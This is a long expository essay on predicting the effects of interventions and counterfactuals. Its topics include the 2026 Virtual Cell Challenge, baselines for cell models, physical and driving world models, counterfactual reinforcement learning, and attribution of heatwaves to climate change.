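Biologists have expression profiles of many millions of cells that nobody has interfered with. A profile records how many RNA molecules a cell contains from each gene, which indicates how active that gene is. Suppose two genes are both active when a cell prepares to divide, but neither controls the other. A model trained on these profiles will learn to predict one from the other. But if a biologist switches off the first gene, the second may not change.

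Perturb-seq experiments avoid this problem. Biologists give each cell a guide molecule that directs a CRISPR system to one gene. In CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), the system reduces the gene's activity, a change called a knockdown, without cutting the DNA. Control cells receive guides that target no gene. Chance largely determines which guide a cell receives, so the experiment resembles a randomised trial with hundreds or thousands of treatments.

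Counting a cell's RNA means breaking the cell open, so the biologist can't profile the same cell before and after a knockdown. Instead, she compares a population of treated cells with a population of controls. Suppose half of the control cells contain 10 RNA molecules from some gene and half contain 20, and the same is true of the treated cells. The knockdown may have done nothing, or it may have raised the count in every low cell and lowered it in every high one. As in the two-coin example, a model can predict the experiment perfectly without showing which happened.

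### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, runs an annual competition in predicting the effects of gene knockdowns. The 2025 experiments all used one line of human embryonic stem cells. According to BiopharmaTrend, teams received data on 150 knockdowns and had to predict the effects of others, 50 for the public leaderboard and 100 for the final test.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a harder task. Arc performed knockdowns in six human cell lines from different tissues, three for the leaderboard and three for the final test. For each line, teams received profiles of the control cells and a list of genes, but no data on how the cells responded to any knockdown. Arc wants models that can predict responses without such data because many cells, such as rare types and those that don't multiply outside the body, are difficult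 or impossible to perturb in the laboratory.

The task specifies every part of a testable interventional question. The prepared state is the cell line, the protocol is a CRISPRi knockdown, and the readout is a profile from a named sequencing method. The predicted distribution is given as 400 simulated cells for each of 300 knockdowns.

Teams could train on any data they had. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, notes that 277 of the 300 genes already had public knockdown data in K562, a leukaemia cell line. Teams therefore mostly had to predict how a known knockdown would act in an unfamiliar cell, not the effects of genes that nobody had studied.

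The final score is the average of six metrics. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers scale each metric so that predicting the whole panel's average response for every knockdown scores 0 and repeating the real experiment scores 1. For example, if the average response gets 0.2 on a raw metric and a repeat gets 0.7, a model that gets 0.3 is a fifth of the way between them and scores 0.2.

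Arc announced the results in November 2026. The top three were:

| Place | Team | Score | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BioInsight AI Lab, at the sequencing company Illumina | 0.440 | Illumina's own knockdown data, combined by statistical meta-analysis |
| 2 | FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.335 | 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model |
| 3 | X-team, at the drug company Xaira Therapeutics | 0.326 | A foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, corrected with earlier knockdown results |

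The winner therefore closed less than half the gap in score between predicting the panel's average response and repeating the experiment. Illumina (2026) attributed its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The next six teams scored within 0.02 of one another. According to DeepTech, the leading teams all started from the measured results of knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them to the new line.

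### What the scores conceal

Wang and colleagues entered the challenge to test whether AI agents, with short daily messages from a human researcher, could keep improving a model for a month. Their first baseline mostly averaged the responses measured in public data on related cell lines. It scored 0.108 on the leaderboard, while the median score among the 1,458 teams was 0.071.

Weighting the public cell lines by their similarity to the new one raised the score to 0.132. The largest increase, to 0.179, came after the agents modelled the size of each response separately from its direction. The final model, VenusCell, scored 0.234 on the leaderboard and 0.220 on the three final cell lines, where it ranked 102nd of 807. The agents also tried neural networks with up to 190 million parameters and a foundation model, but neither replaced the adjusted averages.

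The individual metrics show where the models are weak. The scores below are from the leaderboard:

| Metric | What it tests | VenusCell | Teams ranked 2 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Whether each predicted profile is closest to that of its own knockdown | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average error | How far the average predicted profile is from the real one | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Error on changed genes | The same, for genes that the knockdown really changes | 0.10 | 0.26 |

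Good entries can distinguish one knockdown from another almost as well as a repeat of the experiment could. They are much worse at predicting how much the expression of the affected genes changes, which biologists often want to know.

According to DeepTech, Arc's own analysis also found that the ten best models on the leaderboard had learned what cells have in common but underestimated how much they differ. When Arc compared the effects of the same knockdown in different cell lines, the similarity was 0.55 in the real data and between 0.77 and 0.89 in the models' predictions. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

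The models also predicted too many changes. A real knockdown in the leaderboard lines typically produced significant changes in 22 to 44 genes, but the winning model predicted about 500. Usually, more than nine in ten of those 500 genes had not changed significantly. The third-placed team predicted between 122 and 136, so a higher overall score does not guarantee a more useful list of genes.

### Simple baselines

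A competition shows which model is best, but not whether any of them is better than a trivial method. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared models with a trivial baseline on experiments that activate two genes at once. The baseline adds the effects of activating each gene alone. If activating one gene raises some RNA count by 3 and activating another raises it by 2, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 5. According to the summary in Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026), five foundation models trained on single-cell data and two other deep-learning models all had larger errors than this baseline.

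*PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (Ma and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar result from comparing a simple additive model with GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. Across 30 conditions in K562 cells and 5,045 genes, GEARS had nearly twice the mean squared error of the additive model. The additive model did better in 25 of the 30 conditions, including 15 of the 16 in which two genes changed together. GEARS needs to predict such combinations well to be useful, because there are far too many pairs of genes to test them all.

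Critics of the 2025 comparison reply that its metrics are badly calibrated, and the concern is plausible. If a knockdown changes a few dozen genes out of thousands, a metric that averages over all of them mostly rewards predicting no change. A model that found the right genes but exaggerated their changes could score worse than one that found none.

Weak metrics also affected the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that participants multiplied their scores by transforming their predictions, for instance by increasing the variance. In some cases, random numbers transformed this way beat the top models. *How did we get a regression model to the top* (Turbine, 2025) describes how the company led the leaderboard for a time with a method from 1970 and finished 15th. Arc responded by replacing its three 2025 metrics with six.

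The evidence from 2025 supports the premise that models fail at interventions, but some of it shows only that researchers had not agreed on how to measure success. Beating the panel's average response by a clear margin in 2026, on new cell lines and under stricter scoring, is better evidence of progress.

### Progress beyond the average response

In December 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported a foundation model, CellGemma, that beats a simple baseline across many kinds of intervention (Wang, Mahmoudieh et al., 2026, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*). The team trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and then on experiments with 15,905 drugs, gene changes and other interventions. CellGemma starts from the average response of the population and predicts only how a particular intervention's response will differ from it, so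 training concentrates on what the baseline misses.

The team tested CellGemma in 32 settings that held out drugs, genes, cell lines or combinations of them. They scored predictions by the correlation between predicted and real changes in gene activity, as a share of the achievable signal, which is limited by how well repeated experiments agree. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the population average used as a baseline and 31 per cent for the best earlier model that covered a similar range of interventions.

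The team then used CellGemma to choose experiments. CAR T cells are immune cells that doctors engineer to attack cancer cells carrying a particular marker, and they work poorly when the cancer has too little of it. The team used the model to predict which of 15,000 compounds, and which gene knockdowns, would increase a marker called GPNMB in thyroid cancer cells. In the laboratory, some compounds that were absent from the model's data raised the marker and helped CAR T cells kill the cancer cells, although the effects varied between cell lines.

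This test shows that a model can be useful even when its predictions are much less accurate than a repeat of the experiment. Its shortlist of compounds only has to contain more successes than the biologist would otherwise find, and she can discard the failures after testing them.

### Right answers and right reasons

A model might predict a held-out experiment correctly through reasoning that will give a wrong answer in the next one. *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by asking a language model whether a gene's expression will rise, fall or stay the same after an intervention, and what chain of regulatory steps leads to that result. Its ten test sets cover cases such as new cells, new interventions, and pairs of interventions when the model has seen only single ones.

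An explanation counts as correct here if its steps form a connected chain from the intervention to the gene and include at least half of the steps in a reference chain. Existing models often gave the right answer with a faulty explanation, such as one whose steps would have pushed the gene in the opposite direction.

The reference chains are uncertain. Kim and colleagues extract them from databases of known interactions and keep those that agree with the observed outcome, so a chain may be plausible but not the one that operated in the cell. Their benchmark is better at detecting incoherent explanations than at confirming true ones. A direct check would be to intervene on an intermediate step and see whether the effect disappears.

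Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *VCWorld*, use explanations to make predictions. For each question about a drug and a gene, their system retrieves known pathways and similar experiments, including some in which the gene responded and some in which it did not. A language model then reasons from this evidence to an answer. They report better results than earlier models on a test in which 70 per cent of the interventions were new. Like the leading teams in the challenge, they rely on existing experiments.

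### Scenes that look the same

Models can also fail on physical scenes, for a different reason, because scenes that look alike can respond differently to the same action. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built such scenes in simulation for *Physically Viable World Models*. In one, a ball rolls into a tower of blocks that may be wood or steel. In another, a robot pours a liquid that may flow like water or honey.

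In another scene, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall, and the outcome depends on the friction of the floor. A wall of thickness w, pushed at height h on a floor with friction coefficient μ, tips over before it slides if

h > w / (2μ)

Suppose the wall is 20 centimetres thick and the arm pushes it 30 centimetres above the floor. If the friction coefficient is 0.2, the wall slides, because it would tip only if pushed above 50 centimetres. If the coefficient is 0.5, any push above 20 centimetres tips the wall, so it tips. A photograph taken before the push may look the same in both cases.

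Thorpe and colleagues tested three kinds of model on such scenes. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, named the relevant physical effects but misjudged thresholds like this one. Video generators produced smooth clips that broke the laws of contact or fluid motion. A model that chooses a robot's actions by predicting their results selected motions that looked reasonable but could not work.

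They argue that training on more video won't solve the problem, because videos of different physical systems can be almost identical until someone intervenes on them. They accept that richer interventions, direct access to the physical state or strong assumptions about the physics could identify the system.

Part of the difficulty lies in the questions, however. Even a human engineer couldn't tell from one photograph whether the wall would slide. She could answer that it will tip if the friction coefficient exceeds one third, or push it gently to find out. Thorpe and colleagues recommend both kinds of response when a model cannot identify a hidden property. A test that accepts only one predicted outcome would give no credit for either.

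### Changing a physical law

Scientists sometimes want to know what would happen at a value absent from the training data, such as a stronger gravity. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a model can answer such questions. The paper calls them counterfactual, but strictly they are interventional.

Let z be the state of the system, θ the parameter that the scientist wants to change, and G the rule for how the state changes from moment to moment. Suppose the modeller knows that the rule has the form

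G(z; θ) = θ · g(z) + h(z)

and the model learns the functions g and h. If it learns them correctly for all the states that the new run passes through, its predictions are right for any value of θ, however far from the training data.

If the form of the rule is unknown, the training data cannot determine the answer, because many rules agree at the values in the data and differ elsewhere. Even knowing the form may not be enough if every training run has the same θ. Suppose the state changes at a rate of 5z when θ is 1. The rule might be θ · 5z, which gives 10z when θ is 2, or θ · 2z + 3z, which gives 7z. To choose between them, the modeller needs to know which parts of the rule θ multiplies.

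The team tested the condition on three simulated systems: charged particles on a ring, charged particles on a grid, and shallow water. It compared its models with two others of similar size. One kept much of the physical structure but learned the parameter's role as a black box, and the other had no built-in structure.

| Change from the training runs | Known parameter form | Black-box parameter | No structure |
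|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed charge, ring: models that followed the new motion | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Reversed charge, grid: models that followed the new motion | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Gravity raised from 1.0 to 1.5, water: prediction error | 0.00000000007 | 1.06 | 2,500 |

In the training runs, the particles always rotated in the same direction. Models that lacked the known form tended to learn that direction as fixed and still predicted it when the charge reversed. Enlarging unstructured models, up to 100 million parameters, did not produce one that reliably predicted the change in direction, although the team describes its results on size as inconclusive.

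The condition also predicted where the structured models would fail. When the team changed a quantity whose role it had not built into the models, such as the exponent in the law for water pressure, the error rose to about a billion times its usual size. A model given the missing formula succeeded, so the failure did not come from a lack of data or computing power.

Wang and colleagues' model returns a badly wrong prediction for such questions, although they write that it "refuses" them. Nothing in the output warns a user who doesn't know the true answer. The condition can provide that warning, but a person has to apply it.

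Physicists can often write down how gravity or charge enters an equation, but nobody can do this for most genes in a cell. This helps explain why the leading models of cells depend so heavily on past experiments. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that developers can often check predictions about the physical world against equations or a simulator, but usually need new experiments to check predictions about scientific systems, because scientists only partly know their mechanisms.

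### What a good interventional test needs

A useful test has to hold out the kind of intervention a scientist will ask about. A model that has seen knockdowns in K562 cells may do well on new genes in K562 and badly on the same genes in a brain tumour line. One of the three final cell lines in the 2026 challenge came from a glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Scores on that line were clearly lower, and a typical knockdown there changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. If a test only varies a parameter within the range of the training data, it measures interpolation.

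Close relatives of the test system in the training data can also make a test too easy. To estimate how its model would do on new cell lines, the VenusCell team removed each test line and its relatives from the training data. The organisers of the challenge kept three lines hidden until the end, which matters because teams can tune a model to a leaderboard. The order of the top 20 teams changed noticeably between the leaderboard and the final test.

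The test also has to start from states that somebody can prepare, and its readout has to be fully specified. One of the VenusCell team's practice tests used data with about 54,000 RNA molecules counted per cell, compared with about 20,000 in the challenge. The deeper counts were less noisy, and a change that improved the official score appeared to make the model worse on the practice test. When the team randomly discarded counts until the depths matched, its practice scores tracked the official ones much more closely.

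This requirement creates a problem for Arc, which wants predictions for cells that biologists cannot perturb. Experiments cannot check those predictions directly. Success on six cell lines that grow well in the laboratory is indirect evidence about a rare cell in a patient's brain. An interventional question is easier to test than a counterfactual one only when someone can perform the intervention.

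Every score should be reported beside a simple baseline, and preferably more than one. Comparing a model with the average response shows whether it has learned anything specific about an intervention, and comparing it with the sum of single effects shows whether it has learned anything about combinations. In the challenge, the most demanding simple baseline is the measured response in the most similar cell line, which a biologist could look up without a model. Repeating the experiment shows the best score that anyone could expect.

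Finally, a model should be able to abstain. The 2026 challenge required an answer for all 300 knockdowns in every line, so a team gained nothing by knowing which of its predictions were guesses. Ma and Jiang treat abstention as a valid result of a virtual experiment. Their software checks whether a suitable model exists for the cell and conditions and whether anyone has validated it for them. For example, it abstained from predicting how bacteria would grow on sucrose because the bacterial model had no workable solution even for unmodified cells.

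But a model can run and still be unreliable. In four other conditions, their system's predictions of how well yeast would grow after losing a gene had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the measurements, which is no better than chance. To catch such cases, the software has to check the model's record on earlier experiments as well as whether it accepts the input.

A test that allows abstention also needs a way to discourage models from declining every hard question. One option is a fixed penalty for each refusal. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a refusal loses 0.3, a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being wrong is below 30 per cent. To do that, it needs accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, so the test measures those as well.

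## Whether counterfactual modelling improves decisions and explanations

Current models predict the effects of interventions so imperfectly that developers need a good reason to work on counterfactual questions as well. The fourth premise of the case for interventions is that choosing actions and designing experiments gives them no such reason. But researchers have described decision problems in which counterfactual reasoning seems to give better results than any ordinary experiment. They also use it to explain single events, such as a near miss on the road or a heatwave, which the premise does not cover.

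### Playing against inclination

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl imagine a casino with two slot machines. Which machine attracts a gambler depends on whether she is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, although she doesn't know this. The casino knows, and it uses sensors to lower the payout on the machine she is about to choose. The four combinations of these conditions, shown below, are equally common.

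| Gambler | Lights | Machine she prefers | Chance of winning on it | Chance of winning on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time on either of two machines. The law requires a payout of 30 per cent. Inspectors test this by assigning gamblers to machines at random, and the casino passes because these gamblers win 30 per cent of the time on each. A standard learning algorithm that looks for the better machine finds no difference between them and does no better than choosing at random. But a gambler who always plays the machine she didn't want wins 45 per cent of the time.

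Bareinboim and colleagues propose that a gambler who is about to play machine x should choose the machine a with the highest value of

E(Y_a | X = x)

where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This is the counterfactual quantity we used for people who chose aspirin: how they would have fared under a treatment they did not choose. The casino therefore looks like a decision problem that requires the third rung.

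In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS published with the paper, one reviewer replied that if we can measure a player's intention before she plays, this is "just" a contextual bandit, a problem in which the player receives some information before each choice. If X* is the machine she intends to play, the quantity becomes E(Y | do(X = a), X* = x), an ordinary interventional query with one more measured variable. Another reviewer suggested relabelling the machines as "the one I want" and "the other one", after which an ordinary algorithm would quickly learn to play "the other one".

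The reply seems right, and the three researchers largely accepted it, agreeing that standard methods can solve the problem by treating the intention as context. But they maintained that nobody working on such problems had distinguished the action a player intends from the one she takes, and that the distinction also makes easily collected observational data usable. Gamblers who are left alone do what they intend, so we can learn their intentions by watching them.

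In their simulations, the standard algorithm lost about 150 wins over 1,000 plays compared with a player who always knew the best machine. The same algorithm lost 11 when it treated the gambler's intention as context, and their causal version lost about 1. But as a reviewer complained, the causal version, unlike the version with context, started with the results of gamblers who had followed their inclinations. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from recording the intention, and some or all of the rest came from the extra data.

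In their other simulation, following the results of a randomised trial would be a mistake for half of the gamblers. When the inspectors assign players at random, machine 2 wins 37.5 per cent of the time and machine 1 wins 35 per cent, so machine 2 looks like the better choice for everyone. But people who are drawn to machine 2 win only 15 per cent of the time on it and would win 30 per cent on machine 1. If everyone plays the machine they are not drawn to, the average win rate is 45 per cent.

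The fourth premise still holds in the casino example, provided that the state in the interventional query includes the gambler's intention. Including the intention matters whenever the person choosing the treatment notices things that nobody records, such as a doctor who gives a drug to patients who look frail to her. The remedy, as in the aspirin experiment, is to record her intended choice before randomising.

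### Separating actions from luck

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Training is slow when rewards depend mostly on luck. Suppose the better of two actions adds 1 point to a score, and the weather adds or subtracts 100 points at random. If the agent tries each action once, the worse one will often score 199 points more. If it could try both in the same weather, the better action would score 1 point more every time.

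Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train agents on comparisons of this kind. The agent plays one real episode. A counterfactual world model then predicts how the episode would have gone if the agent had drawn its actions afresh while the environment's random events stayed the same. The real run and the imagined ones form a group of m runs. For a single decision in state s, the training signal is

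ĝ = (1/m) Σ_j (G_j − b_j) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_j | s)

π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in its policy, and G_j is the total reward in run j. The baseline b_j is the average reward of the other runs in the group. If run j earned more than this average, the update makes its action more likely. In longer episodes, the method sums these terms over all steps. Kim and colleagues call this method REINFORCE Look Back (RLB). An older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the same formula, but the randomness in each run is independent of the others.

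They prove that the signal is right on average if the counterfactuals are computed exactly, the environment's randomness does not depend on the policy, and the agent draws its new actions independently. The counterfactuals can come from any structural causal model that gives the right probability for each next state, even if they are not the true ones. In the two-coin example, an agent could use either model of the pill, although the two models give different counterfactuals for every patient.

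The reason is that each imagined run, taken alone, has the same distribution as a fresh run. The average difference between two rewards Y₁ and Y₀ depends only on their separate distributions, but its variance depends on how they are related:

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

The covariance is a cross-world relationship, and Dawid objected to conclusions that depend on such relationships. In Look Back the final answer doesn't depend on the covariance, so the developer may choose whatever relationship makes the estimate least noisy. Researchers who run simulations have long used a similar method called common random numbers. The agent's goal is still interventional because it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and nobody has to believe that an imagined run shows what would really have happened.

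### When sharing the luck helps

Sharing the luck can also make training worse. Let u stand for the random events of an episode and V(u) for the average reward over the actions the agent might take. Kim and colleagues define σ_luck as the standard deviation of V(u), which measures the luck that affects all actions alike. They define σ_inter as the largest standard deviation, for any action, of the difference between its reward and V(u). It measures how far an action's advantage depends on the random events. They prove that RLB has a lower variance than RLOO whenever

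σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter

With groups of four, the guarantee holds only if shared luck is at least 3.8 times as large as the interaction, though a smaller ratio is enough in some cases.

The method does worse when chance decides which action is better. Suppose an agent is learning whether to carry an umbrella. If all four runs in a group take place on the same rainy day, they all favour the umbrella, and the agent learns about only one day, whereas four independent runs would cover four. In a small test of this situation, RLB had 3.45 times the variance of RLOO when there was no shared luck. Their variances were equal when σ_luck was 1.58 times σ_inter, and when it was 3 times σ_inter, RLB had about a third of RLOO's variance.

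Most of the larger experiments had plenty of shared luck. In a guessing game, the agent sees a whole number between −10 and 10 and should choose the same number, but the environment adds a random error to its choice before scoring it. In the browser game where a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds, the obstacles appear at random. In a third task, called task interleaving, the agent learns the result of each choice only after making several others.

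| Task | Measure | Shared luck (RLB) | Unrelated luck (RLOO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game, typical error 30 | Average reward (best possible is 0) | −15.0 | −38.9 |
| Guessing game, typical error 60 | Average reward (best possible is 0) | −25.5 | −56.9 |
| Dinosaur game, exact simulator | Obstacles hit | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Dinosaur game, learned model | Obstacles hit | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Task interleaving, exact simulator | Success | 99.7% | 82.0% |
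| Task interleaving, learned model | Success | 99.99% | 93.6% |

The dinosaur results are less impressive than they look. RLOO's average comes from 15 training runs with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, which suggests that a few failed badly and the rest did well. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that uses no counterfactuals, hit 3.3 per cent of obstacles, the same as RLB. It also matched RLB's best result on a task that required finding a key and later opening a door, but did worse on task interleaving.

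The learned counterfactual model replaces three of every four real runs, but it takes more computing time. For the dinosaur game, 100 training updates took 75 minutes with the learned model and about 7 minutes with the game itself. The learned model is worth using when each real run is expensive, as in a laboratory.

### Editing instead of predicting

Kim and colleagues also argue that a counterfactual world model can be easier to learn than an ordinary one. Their clearest example is a game for up to 60 agents. Each agent receives a number and tries to choose that number, and all the agents share a penalty equal to the sum of their squared errors. Suppose the penalty is 500, and one agent received 3 but chose 5. Its error contributed 4, so if it had chosen 3, the penalty would have been 496. A counterfactual model has to learn only this small correction. An ordinary world model has to predict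 the penalty from the agent's own number and choice, which requires knowing how the other agents tend to play.

They prove a general version. Suppose a developer trains a counterfactual model on N pairs of transitions in which the random events were the same and the actions or starting states could differ. If the right model is among |Ω| candidates, its expected error is at most

(1 + log |Ω|) / N

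The error is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit doesn't depend on how complicated the random events are. An ordinary model must learn the distribution of those events, so in the worst case it needs more data as they become more complicated. The advantage disappears when an action's effects are as hard to predict as everything else.

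Pairs that share their random events are hard to get outside a simulator. For the dinosaur game, the team instead trained an ordinary diffusion model on recorded play. Given the previous frames and an action, the model turns random noise into the next frame. The team ran the model backwards on a real frame to find the noise that would have produced that frame, and then forwards from that noise with a different action. These are Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction. Newly arrived obstacles were closer to the real ones in the edited frames than in fresh predictions, with an average pixel error of 2.3 against 9.6 on a scale of 255.

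The noise that the diffusion model recovers defines one structural causal model among many that fit the recordings. All of them give the right answer on average, so the choice among them does not matter for training an agent. But a biologist who wants to know why one particular cell died would get a vivid answer that depends on how the network happened to organise its noise.

### A drive that never happened

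Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, study a case in which the recording contains most of the answer. A car approaches a junction, and another car emerges from a side street. Afterwards, an investigator asks what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. Developers of driving world models often say that their models can answer such questions, but in practice they give the model only the new action and the video from before the other car appeared. The model has no information about the other car, so it may produce a convincing video of an empty junction.

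Zhang and colleagues change only the motion of the car with the camera. Every other vehicle does what it did before, which satisfies the same-world requirement by construction. They limit the prediction to one second because other drivers need about that long to react.

Nobody can film the drive that didn't happen, so the team used CARLA, a driving simulator that can replay a scene exactly. They ran each of 186 scenes three times. The first run is the recorded drive. In the second, the car with the camera speeds up, slows down or stops, and the other vehicle behaves as before. This gives the true counterfactual video, P. In the third, the car with the camera makes the same change, but the other vehicle never makes its move. This gives a reference video, U, in which the event is missing. They score a predicted video Ŷ by

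[s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U) + d] / 2d

where s is the average similarity of corresponding frames according to an image-recognition network, and d = 1 − s(P, U). A score of 1 means that the prediction matches the true counterfactual, and 0 means that it matches the video without the event. For example, if P and U have a similarity of 0.9, d is 0.1. A prediction with a similarity of 0.92 to P and 0.96 to U then scores 0.3.

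The two models tested, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31 when they predicted from the earlier video alone, so their predictions looked more like the drive without the event. The team then added evidence from the recording by estimating the distance of everything in the recorded frames, working out what it would look like from the camera's new position, and letting the models fill in whatever the camera had not seen. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining.

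Moving the recorded pixels to the new viewpoint accounted for nearly all of this improvement, with scores of 0.68 and 0.67 before the world models had filled any gaps. The models mainly made the picture cleaner. When the team used recorded frames from half a second too early, the scores fell to about 0.4, so the improvement came from evidence about the right moment.

The low initial scores don't show that the two models predict interventions badly. Even a perfect interventional model would often leave out the other car, since nothing in the earlier video reveals whether it will emerge. The models' unfamiliarity with CARLA's images may also have lowered their scores. The experiment shows that users have been asking a counterfactual question of a system that answers interventional ones, and that the missing information was available.

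A driver can't use this method while deciding what to do, because the recording of the next second doesn't yet exist. It is useful for accident investigators, or for engineers who want to know whether new software would have avoided a recorded crash. The replay becomes unreliable over longer periods. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down but keeps walking in the edited video. Correcting this would require a model of how that pedestrian reacts, and nobody could check its prediction outside a simulator.

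### Did climate change cause this heatwave?

After a disaster, journalists ask climate scientists whether climate change caused it. Hannart, a specialist in the statistics of attribution, uses this question in a lecture to introduce the subject. The usual method compares two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability of an event at least this extreme in the present climate, and p₀ its probability in a climate without human influence. Scientists report

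probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀ / p₁

If an event has a 1 in 10 chance each year now and would have had a 1 in 100 chance without human influence, the probability ratio is 10 and the attributable fraction is 0.9.

In January 2026, temperatures rose above 40°C across south-eastern Australia. Imperial College's *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely* (2026) reports an estimate by World Weather Attribution, a group that analyses extreme weather soon after it happens, that human influence made such heat five times more likely. Similar three-day events now occur about once every 5 years instead of once every 25, so the attributable fraction is 1 − (1/25) / (1/5) = 0.8.

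Both probabilities are on the interventional rung. One is how often such heat occurs if people emit greenhouse gases, and the other is how often it occurs if they don't. Nobody can run the second experiment on the Earth, so scientists run it on simulated climates. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) connected this practice with Pearl's theory of counterfactuals.

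"Emissions caused this heatwave" is a rung-three claim because it means that the heatwave would not have happened without them. The attributable fraction is the same lower limit on the probability of necessity that we calculated for randomised trials. With p₁ = 1/10 and p₀ = 1/100, the probability that the heatwave would not have happened without emissions is between 0.9 and 1. It is exactly 0.9 only if warming never prevents a heatwave that would otherwise have occurred.

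We could instead assume that this year's weather in a world without a century of emissions is unrelated to ours. The atmosphere amplifies small differences, so that world would have had a quite different sequence of hot and cool weeks. Under this assumption, the probability that it would have had no such heatwave is 1 − p₀, or 0.99.

However, that figure is a poor measure of responsibility. Suppose a butterfly flapped its wings a century ago and so rearranged all later weather without changing the climate. Heatwaves would occur in 1 in 10 years with or without the butterfly, so its attributable fraction is 0. But the chance that this particular year would have had no heatwave without the butterfly is 0.9. We hold emissions responsible and not the butterfly because of the interventional (rung-two) fact that emissions made heatwaves more frequent.

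We also learn little from the attributable fraction about whether warming was enough to produce the event. In the climate without human influence, 990 of every 1,000 years would have no such heatwave. If warming never prevents heatwaves, 90 of those 990 years would have one in the present climate. Warming therefore has only a 9 per cent chance of producing a heatwave in a year that would otherwise not have one, and whether it does depends on the weather.

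If p₀ is close to zero, the simulated climates are nearly enough to settle the rung-three claim too. Europe had a record heatwave in June 2026, and ClimaMeter (2026) reports that World Weather Attribution concluded such heat would have been "virtually impossible" in 1976. Compared with the climate of 1976, the probability of necessity is close to 1 under any assumption about how the two worlds are related. The choice of comparison year matters, though. World Weather Attribution also found that such hot nights are more than 100 times as likely as in 2003, but the climate had already warmed by then, so this ratio leaves out the effect of earlier emissions.

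### Keeping the weather the same

Another method uses more evidence from the event itself. ClimaMeter finds past days with a large-scale weather pattern similar to the event's and compares those from 1950–1987 with those from recent decades. *2026/11/18-20 Florida Floods* (Faranda and Tabuke, 2026) reported that weather patterns like the one behind the November 2026 floods now bring up to 4 per cent more rain to the north-east of the state and up to 9 per cent stronger winds offshore.

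This method comes closer to the event, but it still compares groups of days. If warming doesn't affect how often the pattern occurs, the pattern is like a patient's characteristic before treatment, and the question is interventional. If warming does affect how often it occurs, keeping the pattern fixed leaves out part of warming's effect, just as a drug's natural direct effect leaves out part of its total effect. The method also compares two observed periods, so it is reliable only if natural variation did not produce the difference between them.

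*DADA*, by Hannart, Carrassi and colleagues, proposes attributing weather events to their causes as a by-product of data assimilation, the daily procedure in which forecasters update a weather model with new observations. Inferring the state of the atmosphere from instrument readings is a form of abduction. A forecaster could start from the inferred state a few days before a storm, lower the sea temperature, and run the model again. The result describes that storm for as long as the forecast is reliable. The calculation works because the starting state fixes most of what follows, as it does in the one-second replays of a drive.

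How much counterfactual modelling anyone needs depends on the purpose. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres needs p₁ and a forecast of how it will change. 21st Century Weather's *Climate change made Australian heatwave five times more likely* reports that, under current policies, heatwaves like January's would come every other year by the end of the century. The city does not need the probability that emissions caused the last one. A court might, but if the estimates of p₀ and p₁ are right, that probability is between 0.8 and 1 for the Australian heatwave. A civil court asking whether emissions more likely than not caused the heatwave could then answer without choosing a cross-world assumption.
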